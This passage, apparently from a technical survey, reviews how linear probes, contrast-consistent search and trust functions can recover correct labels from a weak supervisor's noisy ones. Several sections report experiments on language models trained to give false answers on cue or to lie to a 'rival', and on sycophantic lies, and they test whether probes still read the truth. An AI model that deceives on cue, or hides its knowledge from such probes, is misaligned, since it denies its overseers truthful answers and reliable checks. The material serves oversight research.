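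A probe's accuracy also depends on the features it is fitted to. A linear classifier on word counts can give "incredible" a positive weight, "horrible" a negative one and every other word zero, which matches the supervisor's rule almost perfectly and corrects none of its mistakes. The rule is harder to reproduce from SentenceBERT's output. A probe may therefore do better on activations from which the supervisor's crude rule is hard to recover.

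### Weak labels close to guessing

Systematic mistakes may also fade if they are spread over many weak directions in the activations. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) analyses an extreme case. A weak linear model is trained on a few true labels and does little better than guessing. It then labels a much larger set of examples for a strong linear model. Both models fit all their training labels exactly, with the smallest weights that allow it.

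The features are Gaussian. A small group of directions has a higher variance than the rest, and one of those directions determines the true label. That direction stands out more in the strong model's features than in the weak model's. The strong model's features contain everything the weak model uses, so the strong model could copy the weak one exactly.

Wu and Sahai write the strong model's output as R times the true signal plus independent noise of standard deviation 1, which gives

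accuracy = ½ + arctan(R)/π

Accuracy is 50% at R = 0, 75% at R = 1 and about 97% at R = 10. There is a provable threshold in the number of weak labels. Above it, within the limits of the theorem, the strong model's accuracy approaches 100% as the problem grows, even though the weak labels' accuracy approaches 50%. Below it, the strong model does no better than guessing. The truth is a faint but consistent part of the weak labels, and small weights favour the direction in which the truth varies most.

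These results describe very large problems. In simulations that started from 50 true labels, accuracy rose gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. Wu and Sahai consider the theory relevant to linear probes if the number of dimensions exceeds the number of examples by enough. If the two models have identical features, the strong model can't improve on guessing this way, which is a concern when a probe and a student share a network.

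They expect the student to start imitating its supervisor when there are many more labels than features. They also expect imitation when there are enough labels and the supervisor's mistaken direction has moderately high variance in the strong features. Neither prediction is a theorem, but both suggest that extra data can only help so much. More labels help the probe find the truth when the errors are random, but can also help it learn the errors when they are systematic.

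### Misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a simple relation between the student's improvement and its disagreement with the supervisor. It applies to regression, where the target is a number and the error is the average squared difference:

student's error ≤ weak supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

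The proof uses geometry. Treat each possible labelling function as a point, with squared error as squared distance. The functions that a linear probe can express form a flat surface, and the theorem assumes that the truth is on it. The weak supervisor can be anywhere. Fitting the probe by least squares finds the point on the surface closest to the supervisor, by dropping a perpendicular. The supervisor, the probe and the truth are then the corners of a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

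supervisor's error = misfit + probe's error

The relation is exact for a flat surface and becomes an inequality for other convex sets (sets that contain every weighted average of their members).

Fitting a probe to the weak supervisor's labels removes the part of the supervisor's mistakes that the probe can't express. The probe copies in full any mistake that is a linear function of the activations. With unlimited data, random errors disappear because they are uncorrelated with every linear function of the activations.

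A probe's disagreement with its weak labels may not match its gain in accuracy over them if the probe can't represent the true function. In a synthetic experiment, Charikar and colleagues used a better model to supervise a worse one, and the disagreement matched how much accuracy the student lost relative to its supervisor. So a probe that disagrees with many weak labels may be correcting them or failing to learn the task.

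On three datasets of molecular properties, they trained a linear layer on the output of a pretrained chemistry model, and the gain closely matched the misfit. They also tried choosing among students by subtracting each student's misfit from the supervisor's error. The student with the lowest difference was the most accurate on two of the datasets but not the third. Some of the differences were negative, which is impossible for a squared error, so the theorem's assumptions held only approximately. The method also needs some true labels to estimate the supervisor's error.

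The theorem doesn't cover classification. A logistic probe uses a different loss, and turning its output into hard labels adds a cut-off that the theorem's geometric argument doesn't include. In regression, under the assumptions of Charikar and colleagues, all misfit is improvement. They expect misfit to matter in classification too, but note that the kind of disagreement may also matter there.

### Experiments with linear probes

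A probe can also be more accurate than the labels it was fitted to when those labels come from a real model, not just when they are corrupted at random. Burns and colleagues also ran their AlexNet experiment with a smaller DINO model based on ResNet-50. A linear probe fitted to 40,000 of AlexNet's labels reached 60.7% accuracy, compared with 56.6% for AlexNet and 63.7% for a probe fitted to true labels, so the PGR was 0.58. Perhaps AlexNet's mistakes were hard for a linear probe to predict from DINO's activations.

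In a second set of experiments, Burns and colleagues directly controlled the mistakes in the labels, using activations for SciQ items from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family. The weak supervisor was a linear probe that could use only the first k numbers in each activation vector. It learned from 10,000 true labels, then gave hard labels to 13,000 other items. The student was a lightly regularized linear probe on the whole vector. The student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers.

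With these labels, the student was barely more accurate than its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have copied many of the mistakes. Burns and colleagues then replaced the weak labels with true labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the weak labels' accuracy. The student was then much more accurate than its labels. The activations, the type of probe and the accuracy of the labels were all unchanged, so the difference came from the kind of mistake.

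They also combined the two kinds of error by taking labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers and flipping some at random. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor's labels had been before the flips. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as in the last row of the voting table.

Burns and colleagues also finetuned whole networks on sets of labels that had the same accuracy but different patterns of mistakes. In some sets, the mistakes were random or were the weak model's own. In others, they were on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the items a student trained on true labels was least sure about, or the items that student got right most confidently. Students learned the longest-prompt mistakes much faster than the weak model's own, presumably because length is easy to read from the activations. When the mistakes were random, students often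 kept improving throughout training.

Random flips are a poor test of a relabelling method because almost any averaging will remove them. The SciQ supervisor was unusually easy to copy because it used a subset of the student's features. The errors of a separate weak model are probably easier to copy than random flips but harder than the SciQ supervisor's, and its accuracy alone isn't enough to tell how easy they are to copy.

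### Conditions for an accurate probe

A probe is most likely to be more accurate than its weak labels under these conditions:

- **The mistakes are random or hard to read from the activations.** Burns and colleagues' SciQ experiments are the most direct evidence, because they changed the kind of mistake and kept the label accuracy fixed.
- **Falsely labelled items have many correctly labelled neighbours of the same class.** Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan prove a version of this, and their film-review probe improved only on the class with high expansion.
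- **The probe can express the truth.** Charikar and colleagues' theorem requires this for regression. Their reversed experiment shows that a probe can disagree with its supervisor and be worse.
- **The truth stands out more in the strong model's activations than in the supervisor's.** Wu and Sahai's support for this is a proof about idealised Gaussian features.
- **There are enough examples for the noise and the separation between classes.** Das and colleagues prove this for uniform random errors. With systematic errors, more examples may not help.

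## Probes fitted to trusted labels from other data, or to no labels

Most of the probes described so far learned from the weak supervisor's labels. A probe fitted without those labels can't learn the supervisor's mistakes from them, because its weights don't depend on them.

The probe may still make some of the same mistakes as the weak supervisor, because questions that are hard for a weak model are often hard for a stronger one too. But the probe's labels are useful even if its mistakes are only partly independent of the supervisor's. If two sources are each right on 70% of yes/no items and err independently, they agree on 58% of the items, and the answer they agree on is right for 84% of those.

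Such a probe learns from trusted labels, which are true labels for other data, or without labels. In both cases, relabelling works only if the feature the probe found still corresponds to truth on the new data. Trust functions, which filter weak labels, also use labels from other data.

A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose the activations contain one direction for whether an answer is right and another, perpendicular to it, for whether the accompanying passage contains the answer. Let t and s be +1 or −1 for these two properties. The activations move by a·t along the first direction and b·s along the second. If the two properties always agree in the fitting data, the labels can't tell them apart. A penalised linear probe then weights the directions in proportion to a and b, and its score for a new item is proportional to

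a²·t + b²·s

With a = 1 and b = 2, the score is t + 4s. A new item with a wrong answer that does appear in the passage (t = −1, s = +1) scores +3, so the probe labels the answer "right", even though every label it learned from was correct. With a = 2 and b = 1, the score would be −3 and the probe would correctly label the answer "wrong". The outcome depends on which property is more salient, unless the fitting data include items on which the two properties disagree.

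### Models that answer falsely on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe fitted to trusted labels still tracks the truth when the model's own answers are false. They finetuned each model to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake if it contained "Bob". For example, with Bob in the prompt, the model had to accept an addition result whose first digit was one too high, or, on SciQ, any answer that appeared in the supporting passage. They finetuned eight pretrained models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

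They then fitted linear probes to true labels for up to 4,000 examples with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on examples with Bob. In the Alice examples, the right answer was also the answer the model was about to give, so a probe could learn to predict either one. With Bob in the prompt, the right answer and the model's answer could differ.

Some of the probes read the activations at the end of the prompt. Others read a pair of activation vectors, one from a copy of the item with "true" added and one from a copy with "false" added. Besides logistic regression, Mallen and colleagues tried a difference-in-means probe, whose weights are the average activation vector of true examples minus that of false ones.

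The measure of success is a version of PGR that compares probes with other probes. The floor is the AUC of a probe fitted to Bob's false answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe fitted to true labels with Alice in the prompt. In a harder test, the probes were fitted only to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

| Probe | PGR, Alice to Bob | PGR, Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions |
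|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, paired statements | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Difference in means, paired statements | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression, single prompt | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Difference in means, single prompt | 0.76 | 0.69 |

In the harder test, the best probe had an AUC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. These results are much better than those EleutherAI got from probes fitted to weak labels, although the models, measure and source of the mistakes all differed.

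The averages combine very different results across datasets. In the harder test, the best method recovered 92% of the gap on product reviews but only 49% on subtraction and 40% on SciQ. The SciQ figure is uncertain because the models' answers there changed little between Alice and Bob. Difficulty is also hard to define. Mallen and colleagues measured it by the size of the numbers for arithmetic, and by several language models' average loss on the right answer for SciQ. In practice, the easy questions would be the ones people can check, which may not be the ones that are easy for models.

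### Choosing a layer

Probes on middle layers transferred best. Early layers contained little information about the answer, and probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's false output instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed a rule for choosing a layer without labels from the new data. They measure the probe's AUC at each layer on held-out examples like the fitting data, then choose the earliest layer whose advantage over chance is at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best AUC is 0.90, its advantage over chance (0.50) is 0.40, so they would choose the first layer with an AUC of at least 0.88.

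A rule that picks the earliest good layer might choose badly on other tasks. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, from layer 4 onwards, probes fitted to simple factual statements were almost perfect on similar statements. On negated versions of those statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUCs near 0, so they systematically mistook true statements for false ones. The problem went away in the middle layers, but the rule would probably have picked one of the earlier layers that failed.

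### What the quirky models leave out

The experimenters trained these models to give the false answers, and the same training taught them to answer the same kinds of questions correctly for Alice. This may have made the truth easier to read than in a model not trained on the task. Each prompt also contained a name that marked whether the answer would be true.

Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might also always use a process that doesn't track the truth but gives the right answer on every question people can check. Nothing in the trusted examples would then distinguish that process from the truth. A model that learned to predict what human reviewers believe could behave this way.

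In relabelling, the false answers come from a separate weak supervisor. The probe reads the student before it is trained on those answers, so the student hasn't been trained to answer falsely, which should make probing easier. But the student may never have learned to represent the right answers to the hardest items.

### How far probes transfer

An older survey, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, covered about 1,500 linear probes and 18 datasets, using Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat. From layer 13 upwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe fitted directly to each new dataset. The most transferable probe recovered about 93%. This measure is lenient, because if the best probe is right 80% of the time on a two-choice task, random guessing recovers 62.5% of its accuracy.

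In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of truth, ranging from definitions and logic to facts about fictional worlds. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes fitted to any one kind transferred well to the others, but they did little better than guessing (AUCs around 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user. A probe fitted to examples of every kind did well on all of them, including sycophantic lies. The model's activations therefore contained a direction that worked in all the cases tested, but fitting a probe to only one kind of truth didn't produce it.

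Sycophancy matters for relabelling because a weak supervisor's verdict is also an opinion that the student might represent. Relabelling uses probes on pretrained models, where the results are somewhat encouraging. Probes fitted to other kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from a similarity measure between probes (R² = 0.98). If w₁ and w₂ are two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, the similarity is

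w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. The second probe has to be fitted to true labels for the new task, so researchers can use the measure to explain a failure but not to predict one before they have those labels.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how completely transfer can fail when the fitting data are ambiguous. Each prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Google's Gemma-2-9B for doing this until it lied on every rival test example, then fitted probes to the true bit using only ally examples, where the true bit and the required answer are identical. On rival examples, the final-layer probe's AUC for the true bit averaged 0.006 over three training runs. Its AUC for the required false answer was therefore 0.994,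 since reversing all the labels turns an AUC of x into 1 − x.

Probes fitted to ally and rival examples together had AUCs of 1.000, so the truth was still in the activations. Those probes had true labels for the rival cases, but they also had about twice as many examples, so removing the ambiguity may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also contained the answer, so the probes may only have found a stored copy of it. The result fits the pattern in the quirky models, because a probe fitted to ally examples also worked perfectly in some earlier layers and reversed only in later ones.

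These experiments suggest choosing trusted examples in which truth is correlated with as few other properties as possible. With SciQ, for instance, the examples should include right answers that don't appear in the passage and wrong ones that do. This requires guessing which other properties might matter, and only true labels from the new data can show whether the guess was good enough.

### Contrast-consistent search

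Fitting a probe without labels avoids the problem of finding suitable examples elsewhere. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. For the acid snow item, the steps are these:

1. Write the item as two statements. Both contain the question and the proposed answer, "acid snow", and ask whether the answer is right. One ends in "Yes" and the other in "No".
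2. Run both statements through the model and record their activation vectors, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No". Do the same for every other item.
3. Subtract the average of all the h⁺ vectors from each h⁺, and the average of all the h⁻ vectors from each h⁻. Without this normalisation, the largest difference between the two groups would be the last word.
4. Fit a linear probe that gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ or p⁻, by minimising the average loss over all the pairs.
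5. Take ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻) as the probability that the proposed answer is right.

The loss for one pair is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, for consistency, is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, for confidence, is zero if either statement has a probability of 0. Without the second term, a probe could minimise the loss by giving every statement a probability of 0.5.

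Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" statement a probability of 0.2 and the "No" statement 0.7. The consistency term is (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. If both probabilities were 0.5, the loss would be 0.25. Step 5 gives ½(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.25, so the probe correctly labels "acid snow" as wrong.

If the probe had given "Yes" 0.7 and "No" 0.2, the loss would also be 0.05, but the label would be "right". The loss is the same for a truth probe and its opposite. Burns, Ye and colleagues reported whichever direction was more accurate on the test set, which requires true labels. Relabelling could use the weak labels to choose the direction instead. A probe that is right 80% of the time should agree with about 59% of GPT-2's SciQ labels if their mistakes are independent, and its reverse with about 41%. This could pick the wrong direction if the probe's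 mistakes are related to GPT-2's.

Burns, Ye and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, using models that are now old. Averaged over five models that hadn't trained on those datasets, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a logistic probe fitted to true labels. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy didn't.

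The consistency rule may not have contributed much. Burns, Ye and colleagues also took the difference between the two normalised vectors in each pair and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences vary most. This technique has no consistency term, and was right 70.1% of the time. Most of the method's success may therefore come from the paired statements and from truth happening to be salient.

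On the quirky models, contrast-consistent search did worse than probes with trusted labels. Mallen and colleagues found that it had a PGR of 0.54 when fitted on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. Because it needs no labels, it should be possible to fit it to all the questions, but when they did this the PGR fell to 0.15. It was also sensitive to wording. With Mistral 7B, mixing different prompt styles reduced its PGR on the easy-to-hard test from 0.67 to −0.01, while the PGR of a logistic probe on the same kind of pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. But contrast-consistent search rarely switched to following the model's false output.

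### Other features that satisfy the rule

Truth isn't the only property that can minimise the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any way of dividing the questions into two groups can do so. Let h be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the rest, and set

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

For every pair, the probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms are zero. The groups could be questions with long and short answers, or questions with and without the word "rain".

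The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can express such a division, or that fitting will find it. That depends on which features are salient. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at judging whether reviews were positive. Many of the probes instead perfectly separated the reviews by the added word, and whether a probe did so depended on the random weights from which the search started.

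A more realistic experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice, described as an expert. The two statements in each pair gave opposite verdicts on a review, so exactly one agreed with Alice, just as exactly one was true. The methods predicted Alice's opinion and no longer predicted whether the review was positive. So if human judgement is salient in the student, a probe could reproduce a human supervisor's mistakes even if it was never fitted to that person's labels.

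The opposite problem arises when the task isn't salient at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that a language model can predict from one another. When the method was used to choose the better of two poems, where "better" meant mentioning the sun, its accuracy was no higher than chance, because nothing in the data or the instructions pointed to that preference. Labels are the obvious way to specify such a task, and even poor ones would contain some information about it.

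### The 2026 stress test

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of probe under three conditions that ordinary benchmarks tend to leave out: data with features more salient than truth, unbalanced training sets, and questions with no factual answer. No method was reliable under all three.

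The methods included contrast-consistent search, PCA, and a probe fitted to true labels for the easy task of judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. Other methods used prompting, and one of these repeatedly used the model's own answers as examples for further questions. All the methods used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The researchers used true labels to choose the direction of the unsupervised probes and to pick a layer on which contrast-consistent search worked well, so the results may be better than these probes would achieve in practice.

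#### Features more salient than truth

In one task, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. Canavan and colleagues added an irrelevant feature to one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when a sentence in the prompt gave a professor's answer that matched one of the solutions, less than 5 points when the feature was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. One would expect this order if an expert's opinion is the most salient of the three.

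Another task used political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. The prompts asked whether each statement was factually correct, but the predictions of every method except one family of ensembles matched political leaning better than correctness. This included the probe fitted to trusted labels, so correct labels for an easy task didn't prevent this. When prompts asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the predictions of all but one of the methods matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

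Canavan and colleagues only compared predictions with true labels. They didn't train a student on the predictions, so their results don't show how accurate such a student would be.

#### Unbalanced training sets

If every proposed answer in a dataset is wrong, every "Yes" statement is false and every "No" statement is true. If every answer is correct, the reverse holds. In both cases, the normalisation in contrast-consistent search should remove the average effect of truth along with the effect of the last word. The experiments only partly confirmed this. On maths problems, contrast-consistent search and PCA did much worse than with balanced data when all the training solutions were correct, but at least as well when all of them were incorrect. Canavan and colleagues found the second result surprising.

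They also tested sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, the only method with an AUC above 0.75 was the probe fitted to number comparisons. That probe doesn't use the training set, so imbalance can't affect it. Its AUC was 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model, below the 0.75 that contrast-consistent search reached with balanced data. Their March 2026 summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, partly attributes the unsupervised methods' poor results on balanced data to salient features such as length.

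#### Questions without a factual answer

For the third test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the opinions. They measured this by the share of the variation in scores that comes from within the maths solutions:

½V₁ / (½V₁ + ½V₂ + ¼(m₁ − m₂)²)

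V₁ and m₁ are the variance and mean of the maths scores, and V₂ and m₂ are those of the opinion scores. If the maths scores have a variance of 4, the opinion scores have a variance of 1, and the means are equal, the result is 0.8. If the two sets of scores have identical distributions, it is 0.5.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, including some with AUCs above 0.8 on maths. Some unsupervised methods had learned to separate maths from politics. The method that reused the model's own answers marked all the politically liberal opinions as correct.

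This is a problem for relabelling, which replaces every label, so it gives the student a target even for items with no right answer. Items beyond the model's ability could cause a similar problem. A soft label near 0.5 would do little harm, but these results suggest that a probe's confidence doesn't reliably identify such items.

#### Two attempted remedies

As a first remedy, Canavan and colleagues fitted a probe to minimise both the contrast-consistent loss on the new data and the ordinary loss on the labelled easy task. They hoped that the new data would reveal which features were salient there, and that the easy labels would rule out those unrelated to truth.

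The second remedy was to combine the scores of many unsupervised probes, in case at least one tracked the truth. The probes were 128 or 256 random directions or PCA directions. One version gave each probe a weight of +1 if it agreed with the current ensemble on most examples and −1 if it didn't. Another version, which drew on both remedies, gave each probe a weight that grew exponentially with its AUC on the easy task, so a probe with an AUC of 0.9 counted about 55 times as much as one at chance.

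Both remedies helped in some tests but not in others. Only ensembles of PCA directions tracked factual correctness more than political leaning, but they still tracked toxicity when the target was sexual explicitness. On the mixture of maths and opinions, a PCA ensemble weighted by the easy task was less accurate on the maths than some other methods.

Canavan and colleagues also tried a fix from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024). The fix groups similar pairs of statements and normalises each group separately, which should remove a distracting feature that differs between groups. On the maths problems with a professor's opinion, it did not appreciably improve on the original normalisation.

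## Filtering and mixing labels instead of replacing them

Relabelling discards every weak label, including the correct ones, and uses the probe's label even where the probe's prediction is little better than chance. Filtering instead drops the examples whose weak labels look least reliable and leaves the other labels unchanged. Mixing trains the student on a weighted average of the weak label and a second prediction, from either a probe or the student itself.

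The table below shows what the student would receive for six invented items. Each number is a probability that the proposed answer is right. The filter keeps an item if the weak label and the probe label fall on the same side of 0.5, and mixing gives the two labels equal weight.

| Item | True label | Weak label | Replacement (probe label) | Filtering | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
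| B | wrong | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| C | wrong | 0.9 | 0.2 | dropped | 0.55 |
| D | right | 0.9 | 0.4 | dropped | 0.65 |
| E | right | 0.4 | 0.9 | dropped | 0.65 |
| F | wrong | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The weak labels favour the correct class on three of the six items. Replacement corrects C and E but makes D wrong, so four labels are correct. Filtering leaves three items, two of them correctly labelled. Mixing keeps D correct and corrects E, but leaves C wrong because the supervisor is more confident about it than the probe. All three methods keep the wrong label for F, where the supervisor and the probe make the same mistake.

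Filtering also shrinks the training set. It can remove a false label but can't supply the correct one. If most of the dropped items are hard, the student trains on easier items than it will face later.

### Trust functions

The strongest published results for filtering come from Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*. A trust function estimates the probability that a weak label is correct. Theirs works as follows:

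1. Run the weak supervisor on a dataset with true labels. For each answer, record the last-layer activations at the final token and whether the answer was correct.
2. Fit a small neural network that predicts correctness from the activations.
3. Run the supervisor on the new, unlabelled dataset and use the small network to score each weak label.
4. Keep the n labels with the highest scores and train the student on them.

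The small network is a nonlinear probe with four layers for multiple-choice questions and chess, and eight for maths. It reads the supervisor's activations, not the student's, so it can find a supervisor's mistake only if the supervisor's activations contain some sign of it.

For their multiple-choice experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues fitted the trust function to MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, and applied it to five other datasets. The table gives the results for two open models, with OLMo2-1B (about 1 billion parameters) as supervisor and OLMo2-13B (about 13 billion) as student. AUC measures how well the trust function separates correct weak labels from incorrect ones, and purity is the share of kept labels that are correct.

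| Dataset | Supervisor's accuracy | AUC | Purity | Student, unfiltered | Student, filtered | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 33.4% | 0.996 | 98% | 72.6% | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 50.1% | 0.998 | 99% | 88.9% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.4% | 1.000 | 100% | 54.2% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| SciQ | 60.3% | 0.781 | 92% | 90.8% | 92.5% | 90.7% |
| SocialIQA | 38.5% | 0.689 | 76% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 70.3% |
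| Average | 43.1% | 0.893 | 93% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

On average, filtering closed almost all of the gap to true labels, although the remaining 0.3 points were statistically significant (p = .026). Of the eight students, drawn from two model families, five performed about as well with filtered labels as with true labels, with no significant difference. One did significantly better with filtered labels, and two did significantly better with true labels.

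These comparisons are easier on filtering than they look. All the students in a comparison trained on the same number of examples, so the "unfiltered" student received n randomly chosen weak labels, not the whole set, and filtering paid no penalty for discarding data. The student trained on true labels also had only n of them. The experimenters set n to the number of correct weak labels, up to 2,000, which they could count only by using true labels for the new dataset. (They also describe a way to choose a cut-off from a small labelled sample.)

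OpenBookQA also contributed about four-fifths of the average gain over unfiltered labels. The student scored 65.4% on that dataset before any training. Training on unfiltered labels lowered this to 54.2%, and filtering prevented the drop. On the other four datasets, filtering added 1.6 points on average.

The AUC of 1.000 on OpenBookQA is suspicious, because it would require a model that answers a third of the questions correctly to have activations that perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Overlapping data could explain this. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report training on about 100,000 MMLU questions, which matches the size of MMLU's auxiliary training set, and that set includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. If they used it, the trust function was trained on the true labels of many of the questions it later scored. They instead attribute the high AUCs to the size of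 MMLU, because trust functions fitted to each target dataset's own, much smaller training set averaged an AUC of only 0.82.

SciQ and SocialIQA are a cleaner test because they are apparently not among the auxiliary set's sources. Filtering beat random selection for all eight students on each dataset, by between 0.2 and 2.5 points. The average gain was 1.3 points, much smaller than the headline average.

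A maths experiment shows a larger effect without this problem. The supervisor was Gemma3-1B and the student was Llama3.1-8B. The trust function learned from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, then selected 500 of the supervisor's answers to problems from MATH, a harder dataset. The untrained student scored 45.8%. Reinforcement learning on randomly chosen answers lowered this to 43.0%, while using the ones the trust function selected raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from true labels.

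On competition problems with Qwen3 models, filtering mattered less. An 8-billion-parameter student with a 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor rose from 18.9% to 26.0% with random weak labels, 26.6% with filtered ones and 27.4% with true ones. Only 69% of the filtered labels were correct. Uzunoğlu and colleagues added the Llama experiment because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards are spurious.

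Simpler filters recovered part of the multiple-choice gain. For the OLMo2-13B student, choosing the answers that the supervisor rated most probable gave an average of 75.1%. Putting five solved examples in the supervisor's prompt before measuring that probability raised the average to 77.9%, and ranking answers with public reward models gave 78.4%. Because a trust function needs a labelled dataset, it is only worth using if it beats these filters. Here it beat the best of them by 2.5 points.

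### What the trust function needs

Uzunoğlu and colleagues varied the trust function's inputs in a task where the model has to find the best move in a chess puzzle. The AUC was 0.96 with activations from the last token of the supervisor's answer, but 0.74 with those from the last token of the question, before the supervisor had produced a move. Most of the useful information therefore concerned the particular answer rather than how hard the puzzle looked.

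Later layers worked better, with AUC rising from 0.77 at layer 1 to 0.96 at layer 28. In the quirky-model experiments, by contrast, probes on middle layers transferred best. But here the trust function was tested on the kind of puzzle it had learned from, so the result is weak evidence about which layer transfers best.

The AUC also depended on the number of true labels. It was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. In a separate test, the trust function received only the 16 directions, out of 1,024, in which the supervisor's activations varied most. Its AUC was still 0.87, so the correctness of the supervisor's moves was fairly salient in the supervisor's activations.

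A trust function fitted to one kind of task can fail on another. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues fitted one to chess and applied it to the multiple-choice datasets, its AUC was 0.56, close to chance. The answer format also changed, from a chess move to a choice among options, so the failure may come from the format, the subject or both.

### Filtering chess puzzles

Filtering had more help in the main chess experiments than in the multiple-choice ones. The trust function learned from true labels for puzzles in the same collection, and the supervisor had trained on 10,000 labelled puzzles. Every student then trained on another 50,000 puzzles.

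Filtering helped only slightly with OLMo2 models. The 13-billion-parameter student solved 38.3% of test puzzles with random weak labels, 41.5% with filtered ones and 54.5% with true ones. False labels probably don't explain the whole 13-point gap between filtered and true labels, because 93% of the kept labels were correct. The filter could keep only puzzles that a 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved, and these may have been too easy to teach the student much.

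For Qwen3 models, however, filtered labels sometimes worked better than true ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran two more comparisons to find out why. In one, they chose puzzles at random but matched the difficulty of the filtered set. In the other, they kept the filtered puzzles and restored the true labels. The figures are percentages of test puzzles solved.

| Training puzzles and labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
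|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random puzzles of matched difficulty, weak labels | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Filtered puzzles, weak labels | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered puzzles, true labels | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Random puzzles, true labels | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

Easier puzzles explain most of the gain over random weak labels for the smallest student, about a third for the 4-billion-parameter student, and none for the two largest.

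Restoring the true labels changed 4.7% of the labels and made every student slightly worse. This can happen because the dataset accepts only one move per puzzle, and Stockfish, a chess engine, rated many of the supposedly false moves above the official answer. Some of the filter's apparent mistakes were therefore good labels.

For the largest student, the choice of puzzles mattered more than these corrections. When all the labels were true, training on the filtered puzzles beat training on random ones by 3.7 points. But the filtered puzzles were worse for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter students, by 1.0 and 0.8 points. If a student trained on weak labels for filtered puzzles matches or beats one trained on true labels for random puzzles, the weak labels aren't necessarily as good as the true ones, because the puzzles also differ.

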